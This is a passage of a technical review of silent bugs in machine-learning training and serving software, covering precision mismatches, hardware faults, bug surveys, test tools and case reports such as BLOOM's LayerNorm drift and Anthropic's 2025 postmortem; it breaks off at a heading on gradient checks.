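$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

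Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the average settles on the wrong value.

Developers can correct the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). This ratio is the product of the ratios for every token in the answer, so small differences can compound. If the training engine's probability were 0.1% higher for every token, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer would be about 22,000, and that one answer would outweigh the rest of the batch. If each 0.1% difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the ratio would usually stay within about 10% of 1. Developers often cap large ratios, which steadies training but brings back some of the bias.

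Qi and colleagues instead switched both engines from bf16 to fp16, whose values lie eight times closer together. This nearly eliminated the mismatch, and training became more stable across several algorithms, model families and sizes. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because the model they examined scored about the same in each format before any reinforcement learning (29.9% on a mathematics competition in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32).

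The number format alone doesn't determine the result, though some researchers call it the root cause. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists differences in GPU kernels and in the order of sums as causes. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that two programs can both store their results in bf16 but round at different points. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 and then subtracts 1. It gets 0 if it rounds the sum to bf16 before subtracting, but about 0.003 if it keeps the sum in fp32 and rounds only at the end.

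In models that send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, a small rounding difference can change which experts the program chooses. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the choices made while generating an answer and reuse them in training.

Each engine may work as its developers intended, but combining them causes an error because the algorithm assumes that both compute the same probabilities. A proof about either engine alone would not reveal this error, so the specification has to cover both engines together.

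### Hardware faults that look like noise

Engineers call the errors from undetected hardware faults silent data corruption. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced bit-identical results and any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

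Within a single training step, the faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. They drifted at similar rates on most machines, though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only start the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface determines its speed.

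The faults were usually hard to detect after fine-tuning too. Most models from the faulty machines performed about as well as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than a change of random seed would cause. On the reading task, however, the loss spiked on several machines. Most runs recovered, but on one machine the spike came near the end of training, and the final model scored 0%. That machine produced normal models on the mathematics and science tasks, and in an earlier test of one part of the model it had corrupted only about two values in a billion. Another machine had corrupted about one value in 200 in that test, but its loss never spiked.

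Measuring the faults changed how often they occurred. Detailed checks left the chips idle for longer, which seems to have made errors rarer. One machine rarely made errors under these checks but made them at every step under lighter ones.

Altenbernd and colleagues created faults by flipping single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU. A bf16 number has one sign bit, seven fraction bits and eight exponent bits, which set its scale. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, from 2 for the lowest bit to 2¹²⁸ for the highest. In the first tests, flips that changed a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss. With larger factors, the calculation ended in "not a number", an error value that makes the failure obvious.

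The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, mostly caused brief disturbances. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did far more damage because they fed directly into the weight updates. The next results come from ten seeds with one kind of fault, which changed numbers by a factor of 2⁶⁴.

| Training steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
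|---|---|
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down any gradient whose total size exceeds a limit, could hide the damage. When a fault made that size infinite, the scaling factor became zero, so the program discarded the whole batch's gradient and moved the weights using only its record of earlier gradients. Without clipping, a very large gradient could make Adam's divisor, its record of past gradient sizes, infinite. Every later update to the affected weights was then zero, and training stalled.

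In longer runs with a fault about once every 100 steps, the final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. Those increases are dozens of times the spread between seeds. But Altenbernd and colleagues chose harmful faults and made them much more frequent than they are in real training.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often incidents occur in practice. ByteDance's monitoring system found 18 in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Ma and colleagues cite similar incident rates from Google, which estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta, which reported six in 54 days.

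Repeating a run is a poor way to catch an intermittent hardware fault. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and the loss went wrong only once. They also had an alarm that looked like a hardware fault but came from a software bug. The training framework had read invalid data, and a GPU kernel then wrote outside its allotted memory.

### Software bugs planted on purpose

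Mutation analysis tests a bug-finding tool by inserting known bugs into working programs, creating "mutants", and counting how many the tool detects. Gwardys (2026) used it in *torchtest2* to evaluate a tool that runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model and a single batch of data, typically in about a second. One check replaces the first example in the batch and tests whether the model's outputs for the other examples stay the same. Another tests whether a training step changes every weight it should.

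Gwardys tested a bug-detection tool by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in models. Some of the resulting mutants ignored part of the input, some mixed up examples within a batch, and others left the last layer's weights out of the optimizer. Gwardys developed the tool on 103 models, then froze it and tested it on 191 models from families not used in development. It detected 78% of 2,561 mutants, compared with 40% for an older set of checks and 48% for a monitor that tracked 100 steps of training. Karpathy's guide and others recommend checking that a model can memorize a single batch, but that test detected only 22% of the mutants because many of the planted bugs don't stop the loss from falling.

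Gwardys was careful to count an alarm only if the same tool had raised none on the unaltered model, and a harmless alteration triggered no new alarms from torchtest2. But Gwardys both wrote the tool and chose the planted bugs. The training monitor was also Gwardys's own version of earlier systems, with new thresholds, because the originals worked with a different library.

The tool also found a bug that nobody had planted, in an image model called GCViT from the widely used library timm. The model divides each image into windows and gives each window a summary of the whole image. For a batch of two images, A and B, with two windows each, the windows were ordered A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B. One of image A's windows therefore received image B's summary, and the model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the batch. Replacing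 one function call fixed the bug.

### From planted bugs to real ones

The 78% figure doesn't mean that torchtest2 would find 78% of real bugs. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed the program and six were really questions, which left nine silent bugs, only three of them within the tool's scope. Gwardys also examined 18 silent training errors released with TrainCheck, a tool that monitors training runs, and three of those were within scope. Gwardys could recreate five of these six bugs, and the tool flagged all five. The other 21 silent bugs were mostly outside the model, in places such as the training loop, data handling or the code that coordinates GPUs.

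A tool's overall detection rate D depends on the mixture of bugs it faces:

$$D = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Here w is the share of bugs that are of kind k, and d is the tool's detection rate for that kind. Planting bugs measures d, but the experimenter chooses w. On the development models, torchtest2 reported a failure for 93% of mutants that ignored an attention mask, which tells a model which tokens to disregard. Other mutants left dropout, a source of randomness meant for training, switched on after training had ended. torchtest2 reported a failure for only 3% of these, though it gave a milder warning for most of the rest. The overall failure-report rate for these two bugs could be anywhere between 3% and 93%, depending on how many of each are planted.

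Collections of real bugs are skewed too, because they contain only bugs that somebody noticed. When bugs are planted, the experimenter knows about every one, including those the tool misses. But experimenters can't use planted bugs to estimate how common each kind is in practice, and planted bugs may be easier to find than those left in old, widely used code, which have survived years of testing.

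## Surveys of bugs in machine learning software

To learn which kinds of bugs are common in practice, researchers count real ones. They read public records, mainly Stack Overflow posts and the problem reports ("issues") and fixes that developers submit on GitHub. They label each bug by its symptom, cause and location in the software. Usually two people label the bugs independently, then resolve their disagreements.

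### Early surveys

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues (2018), who sorted 175 bugs in programs using Google's TensorFlow library into seven causes and four symptoms. Humbatova and colleagues also covered Keras and PyTorch programs. They read 1,059 posts, issues and code changes and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. Some of the 92 specific kinds of fault they identified, such as too little training data, are not implementation errors.

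*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam et al., 2019) studied programs that use five libraries. It found 415 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts. About 66% of these crashed the program, and 12% made it behave wrongly without any error. It found another 555 bugs in 500 code changes on GitHub. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the effects of the two sets of bugs, so the study concluded that they were similar. But tests that compare only five libraries can miss large differences. In programs using Theano, for example, silent wrong behaviour accounted for 11% of the Stack Overflow bugs but 59% of the GitHub ones.

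*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,000 fixed bugs in deep learning libraries themselves, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Deeplearning4j. Of these, 514 caused crashes, 188 stopped the software from building or installing, and 243 (24.3%) made it work incorrectly without crashing. The last group includes 13 wrong error messages, so it is slightly broader than silent wrong results.

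The cause of a bug affected how visible it was. Only three of the 134 configuration mistakes were silent, compared with 21 of the 34 numerical mistakes, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Of the 122 mistakes in the shape of an array, 39 did not cause a crash, though one would normally be expected. In one of these, PyTorch added padding along the wrong dimensions of its input and continued computing with the wrong values.

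### The 88 silent training errors

Jiang and colleagues studied only silent training errors, as groundwork for their checking tool TrainCheck. They searched closed GitHub issues for the words "correctness" and "silent", searched forums for "silent" and "bug", and read papers and blog posts by organisations that had trained large models. They kept 88 errors with known causes: 70 from GitHub, 16 from forums and two from industrial reports.

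| Where the cause lay | Share of errors | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| User code | 32% | Missing or wrong calls, badly chosen settings |
| Framework | 32% | Mistakes in the logic of an algorithm |
| Mathematical operators | 12% | Inaccurate results, for example from matrix multiplication |
| Hardware | 12% | Device or driver faults that corrupt memory or communication |
| Compiler | 8% | Incorrect translation of the training program |
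| Other | 4% | |

The smaller shares are imprecise, because 12% of 88 is only about 11 errors. Even in a random sample of this size, a true share of 12% could easily appear as anything from 5% to 19%. The user-code share also includes poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, so coding mistakes by users make up less than 32%.

Most of the 88 errors produced a worse model or a wrong one, and some also wasted computing time. One program resized its images to 1,024 pixels square instead of 224, so it processed about 21 times as many pixels. Loss and accuracy kept changing during training, so the only obvious sign was that each step took a long time.

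### What typical silent bugs compute

Among the 88 errors is the training loop that never cleared its old gradients, because it lacked a call to `zero_grad`. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already in memory, so the program updates the weights with the sum of all the gradients so far:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_t)$$

Suppose the loss is ½θ², so the gradient is θ, and θ starts at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The correct program multiplies θ by 0.9 at each step, so θ shrinks steadily towards its best value, zero. The buggy program looks better at first, because after four steps its θ is 0.14, compared with 0.66 in the correct program. But θ then overshoots zero, reaches about −1 after nine steps and keeps swinging back and forth without settling.

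Another of the 88 errors is creating the optimizer before changing the model. An optimizer keeps a list of the weights it has to update, and if a later change replaces some of them, the list still contains the old ones. The program computes correct gradients for the new weights but never applies them, so those weights keep their starting values. The loss can still fall if the remaining weights are training normally.

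Compilers can introduce silent bugs into correct programs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that should have returned the next number from a stored list each time it ran, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. After compilation it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler did not check whether the position in the list had changed, so it reused outdated code.

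### Compilers, distributed training and model serving

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, records a model's operations as a graph and translates them into faster low-level code. Li and colleagues manually reviewed 2,542 closed GitHub issues that mentioned it between April 2023 and April 2025. They found 116 confirmed bugs that made a compiled model give wrong output without a warning. Of these, 44 arose in translating operations, 39 in managing memory and 23 in recording the graph.

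The most common single kind of bug, with 25 cases, involved operations that overwrite data in place. When two variables share memory, a change to one should also change the other. In most of these bugs, the compiler failed to track the sharing, and the change went to the wrong place or did not reach the other variable.

To see how serious such bugs are, Li and colleagues also examined 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. The compiler was at fault in 138 of them, including 57 silent wrong outputs and 58 crashes.

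*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu et al., 2025) examines software that splits the work of a large language model across many GPUs. Its dataset contains 308 closed issues that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to a fix: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in Megatron-LM. The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behaviour and failed builds. In one silent bug, Colossal-AI kept loading the same prompts instead of moving through the data. In another, DeepSpeed applied the learning-rate schedule after the optimizer's step, so the optimizer used the default rate.

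The main causes in this survey were misused library functions, configuration errors, incorrect implementations and missing input checks. Almost every cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so developers could infer little about the cause from the symptom. Many fixes were small, with 48% changing ten lines of code or fewer. But even a short fix can take a long time to find, and about 6% of the issues stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments.

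In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running trained language models. They attributed 31% to the serving framework's own logic, 26% to the code or configuration of a particular model, 24% to GPU kernels and similar low-level code, and 19% to rounding alone. In over 60% of cases, developers narrowed down the cause by switching settings on and off or by writing a minimal test that reproduced the error. In about half, they compared the output with that of another framework. Although one error lowered a model's score on a standard test by nearly 30%, developers spent months on wrong explanations before they traced it to the model's attention code.

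### Where the surveys disagree

Estimates of how many bugs are silent range from about one in eight to one in two.

| Source | Sample | Silent share |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 415 bugs from Stack Overflow | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 fixed framework bugs | 24% |
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority compiler issues | 41% |
| Wen and colleagues | 61 problems from systematic checks | 52% |

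Much of the spread comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Samples from Stack Overflow favour crashes because an error message gives people something to ask about. Chen and colleagues included failed builds and installations, and without those, silent bugs would make up 30% of their sample. The compiler figure covers only the issues that PyTorch's developers considered most urgent.

Wen and colleagues ran the same checks on 13 combinations of framework and model, whether or not anyone had reported or suspected a problem. Their figure is probably the best guide to what a thorough search would find in new code. It may be too high for older software, because they tested recently released models that few people had yet trained.

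The surveys don't establish whether users or frameworks cause more silent bugs, because most covered only one of the two. Islam and colleagues and Humbatova and colleagues studied programs that use a library, while Chen, Li, Yu, Gu and their colleagues studied the underlying software. Jiang and colleagues included both and found equal shares, but most of the errors they studied came from GitHub issues, where a developer who forgot `zero_grad` has little reason to report it. Most surveys also leave out hardware because they rely on lists of code fixes, which can't include a faulty chip.

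Most of the 32 silent problems that Wen and colleagues found were outside the calculation of the gradient. Eleven affected how the software turned conversations into tokens or chose which tokens to learn from, and ten arose in resuming a run or converting saved weights. In one, the software loaded certain square matrices of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training. A proof that the gradient is correct would not have exposed these problems, because it takes the data and starting weights as given.

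Researchers also differ in how they treat rounding. Gu and colleagues attribute 19% of the silent errors they studied to it, while Chen and colleagues classify only 3.4% of the bugs they studied as numerical issues, a category that also includes plain arithmetic mistakes.

### Bugs that no one reports

A bug can enter most of these surveys only if someone notices a problem, suspects the code, finds the cause and reports it. Silent bugs are less likely than crashes to get through every stage. If there are n bugs of a given kind and each has a probability r of reaching the survey, the share that researchers can expect to observe is:

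$$\text{observed share of kind } k = \frac{n_k\, r_k}{\sum_j n_j\, r_j}$$

Chen and colleagues counted 243 silent bugs and 514 crashes. If a silent bug is less than 47% as likely as a crash to be reported and fixed, then silent bugs are actually more common than crashes. If it is a quarter as likely, there are nearly twice as many silent bugs as crashes. None of the surveys measured these probabilities.

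Researchers then discard many of the reports that do exist. Long and Chen (2022), in *On Reporting Performance and Accuracy Bugs for Deep Learning Frameworks*, counted a report as unrelated to any bug if developers had closed it without a fix as "not reproducible" or "not enough information". A real bug whose effect is hard to separate from noise is likely to be closed for either reason. Li and colleagues had 253 reports of wrong compiler output and dropped 93 that developers hadn't confirmed and ten whose cause remained unclear. Some of the 93 described correct behaviour, but others may have been real bugs that nobody managed to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues likewise kept only well-documented errors with clear causes.

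Yu and colleagues found only nine eligible bugs in Megatron-LM, even though developers have used it to train very large models. That number probably depends more on how its developers label issues and link them to fixes than on how many bugs it has.

Interviews and public records reveal different mixes of faults. Humbatova and colleagues listed the five most common faults from each source, and only one, missing preprocessing of the data, appeared on both lists. Arrays of the wrong shape, which often cause an immediate error, topped the list from public records. The interviews produced four times as many training problems as the public records, and 27 of the 92 kinds of fault came from interviews alone. Humbatova and colleagues had expected this, because people can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question or opening an issue. Interviews also miss some faults, since people can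 describe only the problems they recognised.

Deliberate searches provide the most direct evidence that silent bugs go unreported. *TransFuzz*, the tool presented in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, uses a language model to adapt old bug reports into tests for similar functions. It found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. Wen and colleagues ran checks on whole training runs, but these checks were the first to reveal only one of their 32 silent problems. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the checks, so developers who relied on such checks alone would have had nothing to report from those runs.

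## Case reports from training runs and deployed models

Surveys reduce each bug to a symptom and a cause. A few teams have published fuller accounts of what developers saw while the bug was active, what they suspected and how they found it.

### BLOOM: copies of a weight that drifted apart

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which a group led by the AI company Hugging Face trained between March and July 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. The team had earlier spent several months training a smaller model in fp16, but that attempt failed because the loss kept diverging. For BLOOM they switched to bf16, and Olatunji Ruwase wrote a new optimizer, BF16Optimizer, for Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed.

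BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so the software used tensor parallelism, which splits each large weight matrix among several GPUs. Each GPU kept a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and hold less than 1% of the weights. These copies start out equal, but they stay equal only if every GPU applies the same update.

With a limit of c, gradient clipping changes the gradient g as follows before each update:

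$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

BF16Optimizer clipped the gradients of the LayerNorm layers only on the first GPU. If the gradient's norm was 5 and the limit was 1, the first GPU used a fifth of the gradient and the others used all of it. Adam would have cancelled out a constant scaling factor, but this factor changed from step to step, so the GPUs' copies of the LayerNorm weights drifted apart.

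The loss looked normal throughout, probably because each GPU's slices of the large matrices adapted during training to that GPU's own copy of LayerNorm. The damage appears when developers merge the slices into one file, because a single LayerNorm then has to work with all of them. Jiang and colleagues point out that developers usually merge the slices only at the end of training or when they change how they divide the model among GPUs.

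The BLOOM team had no symptom to misdiagnose. They found the drift after 10 days, while investigating a different error, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. One of the engineers, thomasw21 (2022), in *Sync layer norm*, drafted a stopgap that averaged the copies each time the model ran. It had a bug of its own. The function that added up the copies also overwrote each one with the total, so with four copies the stored weights would have quadrupled on every pass. The log of DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, which is change number 1801 to the library, includes what looks like the permanent fix: "Also clip all tp rank parameters". (A "tp rank" is one of the GPUs that share a layer.)

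Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small language model with each layer split four ways. After 2,000 steps, merging the weights raised the loss by 1.1% on validation data and 2.7% on test data. After 4,000 steps, the increases were 3.1% and 4.7%. They stopped there to save computing time, so it isn't known how large the damage would become over months of training. In its account of the BLOOM run, Hugging Face cites the loss curve as evidence of "a relatively smooth process".

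### Gradient accumulation: a mean of means

Training on a large batch can take more memory than a GPU has. Gradient accumulation splits the batch into parts, computes the gradient for one part at a time, adds the results and updates the weights once at the end. Apart from rounding, the update should be the same as when training on the whole batch at once.

In October 2024, users of popular training libraries noticed that splitting a batch into parts changed the training loss. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, a post for the fine-tuning company Unsloth, Daniel and Michael (2024) describe training with 16 texts per update and getting a higher loss when they split the batch into more parts. When they removed the step that divides the loss by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the fault lay in that division. Many people had attributed the gap to rounding error in the additions, but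 researchers had seen the same gap when they added the gradients in fp32.

Suppose there are G parts, and part k contains m_k tokens with an average loss of ℓ_k. The program should divide the total loss by the total number of tokens. Instead, it took the average of the parts' averages:

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_k m_k}, \qquad L_{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \ell_k$$

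The code's loss matches the correct loss if every part has the same number of tokens. But if one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct loss is 130/110, or 1.18, while the code gives 2. Each token in the short part counts ten times as much as a token in the long one.

A little algebra gives the error for any set of parts:

$$L_{\text{code}} - L_{\text{correct}} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m,\ell)}{\bar m}$$

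Here m̄ is the average number of tokens per part. When longer parts tend to have a lower loss per token, the covariance is negative and the code's loss is too high. Daniel and Michael's proof that it is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, so longer texts must have a lower loss per token. If longer texts had a higher loss per token, the code's loss would be too low. The same formula holds for the gradient, with each part's gradient in place of its loss, so the gradient can be wrong even in a batch where the loss is right.

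Daniel and Michael also measured the bug's effect on a small set of trained weights added to an existing model. Rounding alone moved these weights 0.0068 away from the full-batch result. With the bug, the distance was 0.0196 to 0.0286 and grew with the number of parts. They did not test whether the model's answers got worse.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a fix to its widely used `transformers` library within a day of the report and acknowledged that the problem had been there "for some time". Daniel and Michael credit a researcher called Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021.

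*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traces the faulty formula to pretraining software, which packs texts together so that every part has the same number of tokens. The formula was harmless there, but fine-tuning software adopted it for texts that vary in length. Two other libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had the bug in April 2026.

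Dividing by the total number of tokens isn't always right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists a similar average over all the tokens in a part as a fault in the library TRL, because it makes the result depend on the length of the answers. The guide recommends that developers choose the type of average explicitly instead of relying on the default.

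### Lost gradients in DeepSpeed

Limozin and colleagues found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory and copy the gradients there. From September 2024, a misplaced line of code made it copy the gradients only after the first part of each batch. If a batch had eight parts, the last seven had no effect on the weights.

Despite a bug in DeepSpeed, the program kept running and the model kept improving. One sign of the bug was that the gradients were too small, as a plot in *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* shows by comparing them with the corrected ones. A developer without the corrected version could not have made this comparison. Someone had pointed out the mistake in a comment on the original code change, but the bug stayed in the library for about a year and a half.

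Meanwhile, researchers drew conclusions from programs that contained the bug. The standard way to train a model to reason is supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers reported that newer methods, which mix the two stages, did better. But some of their scores for the standard method came from the faulty software, while the new methods ran in a library called verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. Limozin and colleagues corrected the bugs separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The scores are averages over six tests.

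| Fine-tuning program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Only the averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Only the lost gradients fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The fully corrected program matches verl, an independent implementation, which is good evidence that neither contains another bug of this size. The standard method with reinforcement learning added averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, and the best mixed method averaged 53.2.

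One of the mixed-method papers had a weak comparison score for another reason. Its learning rate was ten times lower, its batch was twice as large and its schedule was different. When Limozin and colleagues ran those settings in verl, the average was 48.3. The buggy program with better settings had the same score, so no one could have told from the score alone which of the two models was affected by a bug.

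The bugs may also have made another model look incapable. Earlier papers reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full instructions used for Qwen, and used a simpler version for it. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full instructions without difficulty.

In 2026 DeepSpeed's developers also fixed a new silent bug in BF16Optimizer, the optimizer from the BLOOM run. *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* explains that the GPUs averaged their gradients before adding the one from the last part of the batch, so each GPU used its own gradient for that part instead of the average. As a result, two ways of splitting the same batch produced different loss curves when they should have matched. In a ten-step test on two GPUs, the training losses differed by 0.103. After the fix they differed by 0.0002, which was the noise floor found in a control run without DeepSpeed.

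If the software distributes examples among the GPUs at random, the gradient from a single GPU is still right on average and is only noisier, although the developers describe the error as a bias. This code would therefore satisfy a specification that required only an unbiased estimate. To exclude the bug, the specification would have to state what the gradient should be for each batch.

### A reward with the wrong sign

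A bug can also change what a model learns to want from its training, in the sense of which outputs earn a reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue a passage in a chosen style, such as positive sentiment. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to maximise:

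$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model being trained gives y a probability of π, and the original GPT-2 gives it a probability of ρ. The second term penalises text that is unlikely under the original model, which keeps the writing natural. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

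While reorganising the code, the team accidentally introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the whole reward, R, and the penalty for unnatural text within it. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty, so the program in effect maximised −r with the penalty intact. If the bug had reversed only R, the penalty would have become a bonus for unnatural text, and the model would have produced gibberish.

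Under the correct objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·exp(r/β). The bug changes this to ρ·exp(−r/β). For example, if β is 1 and the original GPT-2 gives equal probability to two continuations with scores of +2 and −2, the correct program would train the model to produce the higher-scoring one about 55 times as often as the other, and the buggy program would reverse that ratio.

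OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run that produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a run that was going wrong.

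Neither account mentions a mistaken diagnosis, but someone who saw only the model's output could easily have blamed the reward model or the labellers. Ratings did cause a separate problem in the same project. The summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with the labellers, who were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The code worked as intended, and the fault lay in the ratings. In both cases, the models learned to score well on the objective they were given, so a rising reward would not have distinguished the bug from the poor objective.

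*What Broke & Why* also describes a bug in TRL that kept the reward flat. When the program generating answers was paused to save memory and then restarted, TRL failed to load the newly trained weights, so the old model kept producing the answers. There was no warning, and a developer could reasonably have concluded that the reward was flat because the task was too hard.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

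In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's language model Claude was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated and found three bugs.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

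On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. They reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug had a longer history. Claude computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then chooses at random among the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when it was supposed to always choose that token. They added a workaround.

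They later traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to fp32 to make them faster. In a simplified example, suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in fp32. Another operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses bf16 values, in which 0.4010 rounds to 0.4004. It therefore drops the most probable token.

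In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing errors among the less probable ones. The bug made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

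The failure was hard to diagnose because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the error on TPUs and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there. Anthropic then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

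Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with the errors. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation.

An error that affects few requests is hard to detect from an average test score. Suppose the routing error lowered the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 70%. The average would fall by 0.08 points if the error affected 0.8% of requests, and by 1.6 points if it affected 16%. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so one round of testing would almost certainly miss the smaller fall and could easily miss the larger one. A test whose questions bypassed the routing system could not detect the error.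 Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### Why these cases don't give a frequency

One well-documented case, such as BLOOM's, is enough to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to estimate how often such faults occur, because nobody knows how many other large runs had one or how many teams looked for one.

Published cases are skewed, like the surveys' samples. Users could compare results with gradient accumulation on and off, but many bugs don't allow such a comparison. The BLOOM team found their bug by accident. Most of the training bugs described here were in open software, where outsiders can read the code, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail. The detection times, from one night to three years, come only from bugs that someone eventually found, so they probably understate how long silent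 bugs last.

Systematic checks like those of Wen and colleagues would give a better estimate, but no one has published any for the private training runs of large AI companies.

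## What tests and run-time checks catch

Developers can find many silent bugs without finishing a training run. They need to check something whose correct value is known, such as the gradient of one function, the relation between two outputs, or the weights on two GPUs after a single step.

### Checking a gradient

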